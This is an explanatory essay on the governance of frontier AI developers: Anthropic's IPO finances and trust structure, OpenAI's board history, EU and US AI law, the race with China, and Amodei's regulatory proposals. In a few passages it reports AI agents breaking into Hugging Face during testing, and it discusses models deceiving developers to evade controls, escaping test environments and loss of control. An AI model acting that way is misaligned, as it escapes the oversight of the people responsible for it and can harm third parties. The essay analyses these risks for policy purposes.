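There is some evidence of short-termism in ordinary business. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed more than 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. AI companies under similar pressure might well cut safety testing. Yet AI investors seem willing to wait for their money. Anthropic is reportedly seeking a valuation above $2 trillion, based partly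 on its own forecast of 2028 revenue, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026).

The chemical company DuPont shows how much harm a patient company can do. For decades it released a toxic chemical used in making Teflon, and the pollution eventually cost it about $1 billion. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales examined internal documents from the lawsuits in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017) and ruled out ignorance, bad luck and bad governance as explanations. They concluded that polluting was the profitable choice at reasonable estimates of the chance of getting caught. This is a single case, but it shows why freeing managers from impatient shareholders may not be enough unless someone also has the power and a reason to turn down profitable but harmful choices.

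### Bills that fall due whatever happens

AI developers buy much of their computing power years in advance. When Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, it had to disclose how much it had promised to pay. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that an early draft of the filing listed at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote. A revised prospectus puts its total commitments at $895.4 billion as of 30 September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The difference between the two totals doesn't measure how much Anthropic added, because the September figure was reported on a different basis from later ones, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing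 Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company's five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the equipment. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, so revenue must grow by half just to cover those deals. Its existing products are very profitable before research costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers. Most of its computing budget went to training, research and internal use, which will pay off only if customers buy the resulting models.

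If a company owes the same amount whether it releases a model in March or June, its choice of month should depend on the extra revenue from releasing in March, not on the bill. But fixed bills still make slowing down harder, because the company can't save money by using less computing power while it waits, and a long enough delay might leave it unable to pay. As its finances get worse, it also has less to lose from a gamble.

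The terms of some deals add to the pressure. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Interest on the Broadcom notes compounds instead of being due in cash, so every dollar Anthropic borrows this way grows to about $1.54 after five years.

Anthropic also tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models. As Observer argues, business customers will choose the cheapest of several models that do a job equally well, so an older model soon earns less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who analyzed the filing closely in his newsletter, thezvi, thinks that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the commercial pressure is strongest on the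 kind of research that could bring about a singularity.

Anthropic may be able to afford to delay a model. At the end of June it had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay the $103 billion a year for about 15 months with no revenue. Customers want more computing power than it can supply, so it could use the machines intended for a delayed model to serve existing ones. It can also cancel most of an agreement with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, at 90 days' notice. The accounts show that Anthropic has a motive to release models quickly, which would become much stronger if sales fell, but they don't show that it has released anything unsafe as a result.

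### Permission to put safety first

The directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders, who can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are instead public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and consider the people their company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, describes the company's purpose as building advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run.

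This gives directors a legal defence if they turn down a profitable release. Anthropic tells investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities even if this lowers the value of their shares in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But the duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors strike the balance, and the courts accept almost any informed and disinterested decision. Someone harmed by an AI system can't sue on this ground. Anthropic said something similar about its governance in 2023, explaining that the legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. Both companies have therefore put another body above their directors.

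### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a business arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the business and had no duty to make profits for investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff campaigned for his return. He returned five days later, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned, as recounted in TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

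The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder vote overruled them. But they depended on the company's 770 employees, and *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of them threatened to leave for Microsoft. Had they gone, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly anyone in it. Many employees had a strong reason to oppose the directors because they owned stakes in OpenAI, which was then worth more than $80 billion, and the dismissal put the value of those stakes at risk.

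The episode is less useful as a test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, blamed the dismissal on a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board and found that concerns about product safety had not led to it, although reports at the time had given safety as part of the reason. The directors also said very little in public about their reasons. Employees might have been less united if the board had shown them a specific model and explained why it was dangerous.

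In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Among other conditions, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, required directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. On paper this is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which only has to balance the two.

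OpenAI argues that its commercial success and its mission support each other. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth and the more it can spend on good causes. But the stake, which was about 26% at the time, also gives the Foundation some of the company's incentive to release early. If it owned 26% of the company in the illustrative example, the early release would bring it $5.2 billion and an expected loss of $0.26 billion. Only its mandate and its directors' consciences would give it reason to oppose the release.

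### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids that conflict because its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share with no economic rights, and it can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic justifies the trust as a way to account for externalities. Customers and suppliers can bargain with the company for better terms, but the general public can't, so Anthropic argues that someone on the board should answer to a body that represents the public's interests.

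Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the economist Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist now fill four of the five seats. The original five included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Independent generalists may be harder for the company to influence, but they will depend more on others to tell them how dangerous a model is. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that in 2023 the trustees had a broad right to ask the company for information, though it could withhold some for reasons such as customer confidentiality.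 The three lawyers advised Anthropic on the trust's design.

The trust can't stop a release or dismiss the chief executive itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that it has no authority over daily management or strategy. It can, however, replace directors until the board is willing to act. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, a majority, but had left one empty. Its directors therefore made up only half of the board, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

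The share sale adds a second centre of power. Anthropic will issue a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many shares Anthropic sells to others.

| Who | What they can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Elect and remove a majority of directors | No role in management |
| Co-founders | Elect the other directors and decide general shareholder votes | A majority of them must agree; the share lapses 90 days after fewer than three remain |
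| Public shareholders | Cast up to 49.9% of general votes | Can't outvote the founders, but decide how the founders' share votes if the founders are deadlocked |
| Employees | Vote on a few special matters | Their voting shares lapse when the founders' share does |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | Own a financial stake, mostly without votes | Can still apply pressure through contracts |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can influence AI companies without having votes. They invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and sell its models, while developing competing models. CNA reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. In 2023, Microsoft helped reverse the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman by offering jobs to him and OpenAI's staff.

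Anthropic says that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Founder control protects the company from impatient investors, but it may not protect anyone else, because a controlling founder can also ignore shareholders who want more safety. Meta, which is also controlled by its founder, agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after resisting for years the activist shareholders who had raised the issue.

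Anthropic's founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, each founder's shares would be worth about $21 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge makes personal greed a less likely motive, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a high share price.

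### Who can overrule the trust

The power to overrule the trust appears to have moved from investors to insiders. In the original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this a "failsafe", but critics saw it as a serious weakness. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders didn't like. In October, loops found no shareholder override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public.

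After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the people the trust is meant to supervise will be able to abolish it, while investors who buy shares on the stock market won't be able to do so by themselves. The trust would become much more powerful once most of the founders left. At that point, according to The Standard, directors would also start to serve staggered three-year terms, which would make a hostile takeover harder.

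### Do guardians backfire?

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which Gioino describes, Harvard Law School professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that bodies like these can harm both investors and the mission they are supposed to protect. Fried and Reiter know of only three businesses that have given "mission guardians" power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

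When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, and several American states sold investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the product in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice-cream business.

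Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats, and leading researchers concerned about safety later left the company, while Altman stayed. Fried doesn't think the 2025 restructuring solved the problem. He says Altman selected the current board, nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and these directors are hardly more constrained than the old ones were. He expects no trouble from them soon, but their successors might be less agreeable. If the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement.

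He prefers Anthropic's design because, when he discussed it in June, a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust. Given this "kill switch", he expects the trustees to push the company somewhat towards its mission and to back down if investors object strongly. But investors would object most strongly to the most expensive decisions, such as holding back a very profitable model, so a trust that always backs down can't close the gap in the illustrative example. The kill switch eases Fried's worry that guardians will have too much power, but aggravates the worry of critics at AI Lab Watch that they will have too little.

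The failures at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI are weak evidence that guardians usually backfire. The Ben & Jerry's dispute was about politics rather than product safety, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed under an ordinary board. Similar arrangements have lasted for decades in Denmark. At the drug company Novo Nordisk, for example, a foundation holds about three-quarters of the votes with little more than a quarter of the shares. But these Danish foundations depend largely on dividends from the company, so they have more reason than Anthropic's trustees to agree with other shareholders.

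Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients in 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic. Anthropic was more cautious in its description of the trust, which it called an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend to others. It also argued that safety and commercial success rarely conflict in daily business, and that the trust is mainly for extreme events. This answers part of Fried's criticism, since trustees who seldom interfere are less likely to start a fight like the one at Ben & Jerry's. But the pressure on OpenAI's board came from employees and a business partner rather than from formal voting rights, and Anthropic depends on employees and business partners too.

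Fried's case for the design also needs revising if investors no longer hold the kill switch. Trustees would then have less to fear from investors and more from the founders. Trustees and founders may never clash, because the founders say that safety is their purpose too. But if the trust's directors tried to hold back a model that the founders wanted to release, employees might have the deciding votes. Many of them, like OpenAI's staff in 2023, own shares that a long delay could make less valuable.

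## Weak public oversight, and why governments hold back

Trustees and directors may fail to hold back a dangerous model, especially if the company's employees and business partners oppose them. Governments don't depend on the company in the same way, and they can bind every developer in their territory. In the United States, drug companies can't sell a new medicine and airlines can't fly a new type of aircraft until a federal agency has approved it. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires such approval for frontier AI models.

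### The four parts of oversight

Public oversight consists of information, standards, the power to stop an activity, and penalties. A restaurant inspector, for example, can enter the kitchen, compare it with a hygiene code, close the restaurant and fine the owner. If any of the four is missing, the others are much less effective. An inspector who can only read the owner's own report won't learn about mice the owner didn't mention, and a fine smaller than a weekend's takings won't make the owner clean the kitchen.

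An AI system can do damage before its release. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Full recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company, possibly with models that no customer had ever used. Oversight that begins at release would come too late to prevent the break-in or oversee the self-improvement.

### Frontier AI law in December 2026

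The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and adds duties for those that could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must look for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. An open licence doesn't exempt them (Arab48, 2026, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*). Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models itself, restricting market access and imposing fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

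The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, so the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, which California doesn't require.

| Rule | Information | Standards | Power to stop | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incident reports; the Commission can demand documents and test models | Companies must assess and reduce large-scale risks | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
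| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans; incident reports, usually within 15 days | Companies write their own plans and must follow them | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours | Much as in California | None | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| White House accord | Outside evaluators report to a committee of the company's board | Companies choose their own controls | None | None |

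For a company with Anthropic's current revenue of about $68 billion a year, the maximum penalty would be about $2 billion under the European law and about $1 million under California's.

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside evaluator and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems. The accord is voluntary, and it neither creates a government auditor nor sets a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories accept that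 "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

Only some of these rules cover training and internal use. California requires large developers to summarize, for the state's emergency office, their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The European duties begin during training if the company later puts the model on the market. But the AI Act includes a recital, a passage that guides how courts read the law, exempting models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A model that a company kept for its own AI research might therefore be exempt. None of the rules expressly gives a public authority the power to halt a training run.

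Enforcement has barely begun, and no fine under any of these laws appears to be public. In late August the Commission sent its first formal questions to leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent separate questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies. In California, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in February that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own plan required, which OpenAI denied. Because companies write these plans, such disputes will often depend on what a company meant by the wording of its plan.

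### Regulators know less than developers

A developer can watch its models every day, while a regulator mostly sees what the developer chooses or remembers to report. If a company's monitoring catches 60% of the incidents its models cause, and the company reports 80% of those, the regulator hears of 48%. Fines for hiding incidents could raise the reporting rate but not the detection rate, which depends on how well the company monitors its own systems.

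Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. The Commission had just sent the two companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. It was still asking for this count months after agents had attacked Hugging Face.

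Outside testing closes only part of the oversight gap. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for several developers, says these tests can show whether a model can do something dangerous. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, testers may also need its instructions, tools, permissions and activity logs. Even then, a serious risk might appear only in a combination of conditions that nobody thought to try, he adds in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

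The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to report certain events within 72 hours, even if nobody had been harmed. These events include theft of a model, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, so a company couldn't just fix the hole and say nothing. The requirement would help with incidents that companies know about, but it could also give them a reason to look less hard for others unless the law also required good monitoring.

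### Rules that arrive late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a town could easily have planned around buses instead of cars in 1910, when hardly anyone foresaw the traffic. By 1960 its residents had bought houses they could reach only by car.

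The European law shows how long the early stage can take. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add most of the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those rules became enforceable more than five years after the proposal. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar complaint about recent policy, writing that early government actions were "at least a year out of step" with progress in AI.

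Delay also helps create the second half of the dilemma. AI companies have signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power, and many ordinary savers now own their shares. A rule that would have cost a few founders money in 2020 could hurt suppliers, customers and pension funds in 2027.

People draw opposite lessons from this. The newsletter Hyperdimensional argued in 2025 that governments should learn before they regulate. Its *Be It Enacted* proposed that large developers publish how they test and limit risks, that ordinary courts deal with any harm, and that states hold off on certain kinds of AI law for three years. Waiting for better information makes sense if mistakes are small and reversible, but much less if the first serious mistake might be impossible to recover from, or if AI research speeds up so much that three years bring what used to be ten years of progress.

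Legislators can avoid part of the dilemma by setting the aim in law and letting an agency update the details. In its June legislative framework, Anthropic suggests that an agency review, at least once a year, which developers the rules cover. Delegating the details makes rules quicker to change, but it gives more discretion to officials, who may know less than the companies advising them.

### Concentrated interests and a diffuse public

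In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and spare 300 million people an average of $100 each in expected harm. The public would gain $30 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting it. A citizen would gain her $100 whether or not she campaigned for the rule, so she may reasonably decide not to. People in other countries and future generations also have something to lose, but they can't vote on the rule.

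The spending broadly fits this account. According to their federal disclosures, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Meta's total covers everything it lobbies on, including children's safety and privacy. The sums for elections are larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favour lighter regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

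But AI companies don't all lobby for the same thing. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Political spending hasn't always worked, either. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed the plan as "too blunt", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

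Olson's argument also weakens once a topic becomes important enough for people to vote on. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, as saying that voters showed in November's elections that they were "unhappy about AI". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised legislation, but Steven Cohen, another academic quoted in the article, expects Trump to veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Lobbyists have the most influence at this point, because they only have to persuade enough legislators to do nothing.

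### "If we slow down, China wins"

Trump has used the danger of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

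1. Safety rules would slow American developers down.
2. Chinese developers wouldn't slow down too.
3. The delay would be long enough for China to take the lead.
4. Whoever leads at the decisive moment will keep a lasting advantage.
5. A Chinese victory would be worse than the added risk of disaster from going faster.

The argument fails for rules that hardly slow anyone down. Reporting an incident within 72 hours takes some staff time, but no country will lose a technological race because of it. The first premise is much stronger for rules that would make developers wait.

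Evidence on the second premise is mixed. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece about Amodei's proposals, reports that researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a five-stage plan in September for AI that improves its own successors. But it also notes that China's official AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement. The Chinese government may therefore see some danger in it without being ready to stop its own companies. Anthropic has conceded that a meaningful slowdown would need agreement between leading laboratories in several countries, and CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* gives this as a reason to think the race can't slow down.

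How long the United States can delay without falling behind China depends on the size of its lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. On one index that Hot Air cites, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November. A single index may miss important differences, though, and it doesn't cover models that American companies haven't released. Amodei wants to protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off Chinese access to foreign data centres and guarding American models against theft. If those measures worked, they would give American developers more time to be careful. But they might also convince China that the United States wanted to cripple it, which would make an agreement harder.

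The last two premises can both be true without justifying a race. Suppose racing gives the United States a 95% chance of finishing first, with AI that has a 70% chance of being safe, and careful work would raise the chance of safety to 90%. Suppose also that Americans consider any Chinese victory as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1 in the basic race model). Racing then gives them a 66.5% chance of a good result (0.95 × 0.7). Careful work is better if it leaves them at least a 74% chance of finishing first (0.665 ÷ 0.9). If care raised the chance of safety only to 72%, they would need a 92% chance of finishing first. The decision therefore depends mainly on how much a delay would improve safety, which the slogan leaves out.

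*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2024), argues that the beliefs that make winning a race to superintelligence seem vital also make racing extremely dangerous. It accepts that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A state about to lose would then have a strong motive for sabotage or even war. The winner might lose control of a system it had built in a hurry, and if it kept control, the few people in charge of that system could become too powerful for democracy to restrain.

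Katzke and Futerman call the resulting situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate if it could be sure that the other would too, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather cheat even if the other keeps its word. If this is right, inspections that let each government check on the other could be enough to end the race. But this depends on both governments taking the dangers of winning seriously. If a leader expects to win safely, they have no reason to prefer an agreement to victory, and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

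In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warn that talk of an AI race can encourage developers to cut corners, make cooperation harder and start a real race where none existed. In 1960, for example, John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" that supposedly favored the Soviet Union, when the United States was far ahead. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh recommend presenting AI as a shared project that benefits everyone. That advice was easier to follow in 2018 than it is now that Chinese and American models are so close in capability. Changing the language won't remove a real rivalry, but it may give politicians more room to make a deal.

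China responded publicly to Amodei's September essay with suspicion. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had proposed cooperation on safety alongside tighter export controls, and Chinese officials understandably paid more attention to the controls.

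After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither obliges anyone to slow AI development. But learning about a rival's accidents may make a government more willing to believe that the rival is worried too, and cooperation in a trust dilemma requires that belief.

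### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published a proposal for American legislation on 30 November. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risks isn't fixed, because developers and governments can change it by what they decide. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to steer. He sets out five principles:

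1. Risk assessment. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they released it. They would disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
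3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to give outside experts roughly the same access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices.
4. A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, companies couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research would probably be exempt.
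5. Pacing the frontier. An agency would set safety and security requirements for each level of capability and block the training or use of models that exceeded a threshold without meeting them.

Together these would fill the largest gaps in current law, because they cover training and internal use and include a power to stop. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers the fifth principle to a cap on computing power but proposes no thresholds. Those thresholds would determine how strict the law is. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

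The 90-day waiting period would give people time to study a new model before it helped to design the next one. Developers could continue their research with the previous model in the meantime, but the wait would recur with every major advance. Its effect would grow as AI did more of the research. If a new model made research only 10% faster, developers would lose about nine days' progress by waiting 90 days to use it. If it made research ten times as fast, they would lose 810 days' worth at the old speed. The rule would therefore slow developers most when full recursive self-improvement was closest, as intended. A company would also have most to gain from breaking the rule then, and inspectors would need access to its computers to notice.

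Some critics think the principles are too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz supports risk reports and testing but doubts that either would have "teeth", since a company could satisfy the wording without doing the work. He also says companies that promised evaluators employee-like access haven't fully provided it, partly because they have secrets to protect. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would remove the need to judge each model separately, but lawmakers would still have difficulty deciding where to draw the line, and the question of what China would do would become even more pressing.

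### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is common, because established companies can use regulation to keep competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging start-ups.

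Hot Air complains that many experts able to evaluate frontier models have financial or personal ties to Anthropic, so mandatory evaluators would put the company's friends inside its rivals. Some of the article is insinuation, but the shortage of independent experts is a real problem. Julie Andersen Hill, an authority on banking regulation quoted by 凤凰网科技, notes that constant supervision is expensive and can strengthen large firms that can absorb the cost. She also thinks that if AI companies could choose their evaluators, control what they saw and ignore their findings, the evaluators would look much like an internal compliance department.

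Critics can cite the companies' own drafts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a plan from OpenAI and found that it specified preemption, the overriding of state laws, far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the federal system would need. Anthropic showed a few congressional offices a draft bill that also included preemption, and the draft leaked in September. Mowshowitz, who generally favours strong regulation, called it unacceptable. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that preemption should be narrow and that the company would revise the text. Amodei's November essay opposes broad preemption more firmly than the draft did.

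The dangers may still be real even if the companies warning of them would profit from regulation. It is better to judge a proposal by whom it would restrain. A waiting period most hurts the company with the best new model, so it would help Anthropic if Anthropic were behind and hurt it if Anthropic were ahead. Governments could reduce the danger of capture by choosing and paying the evaluators themselves. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry.

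Sacks's objection also applies to having no rules. Companies that successfully lobby against regulation shape policy in their own interest too, and this can be harder for the public to see because there is no written rule to read.

### The power to block a model

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator would be the weak point of Amodei's plan. As Freedom Bunker reports, he objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI with human interests but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An administration could use that power to punish a company that criticised it or to favour one that donated to it.

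In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic went to court. A government with authority over every frontier training run could apply much more pressure.

Amodei argues that any decision to block a model should follow a clear administrative process, "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", as Stanton quotes him. Anthropic's leaked draft offered more protection because it would have required the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a model, with an independent evaluator's assessment in support. Court approval makes abuse harder but takes time, and there may not be much if a model is already copying itself or attacking other companies. Emergency powers in other fields often let an official act immediately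 and have a court review the order within days. A similar arrangement for AI would protect companies better against a long political ban than against a short, badly timed one.

A weak regulator can still be unfair. Governments already influence AI companies through contracts, export licences and private phone calls, without having to publish their reasons. A statute that listed the grounds for blocking a model and required evidence could limit officials as well as companies.

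### Small developers and open models

Amodei says his rules are for frontier companies and wouldn't burden small ones. Hot Air quotes a critic who points out that Anthropic's draft bill defined a frontier model as one trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. California and New York set the line at 10²⁶, and both apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A high revenue threshold protects start-ups, but it could miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely as training methods improve.

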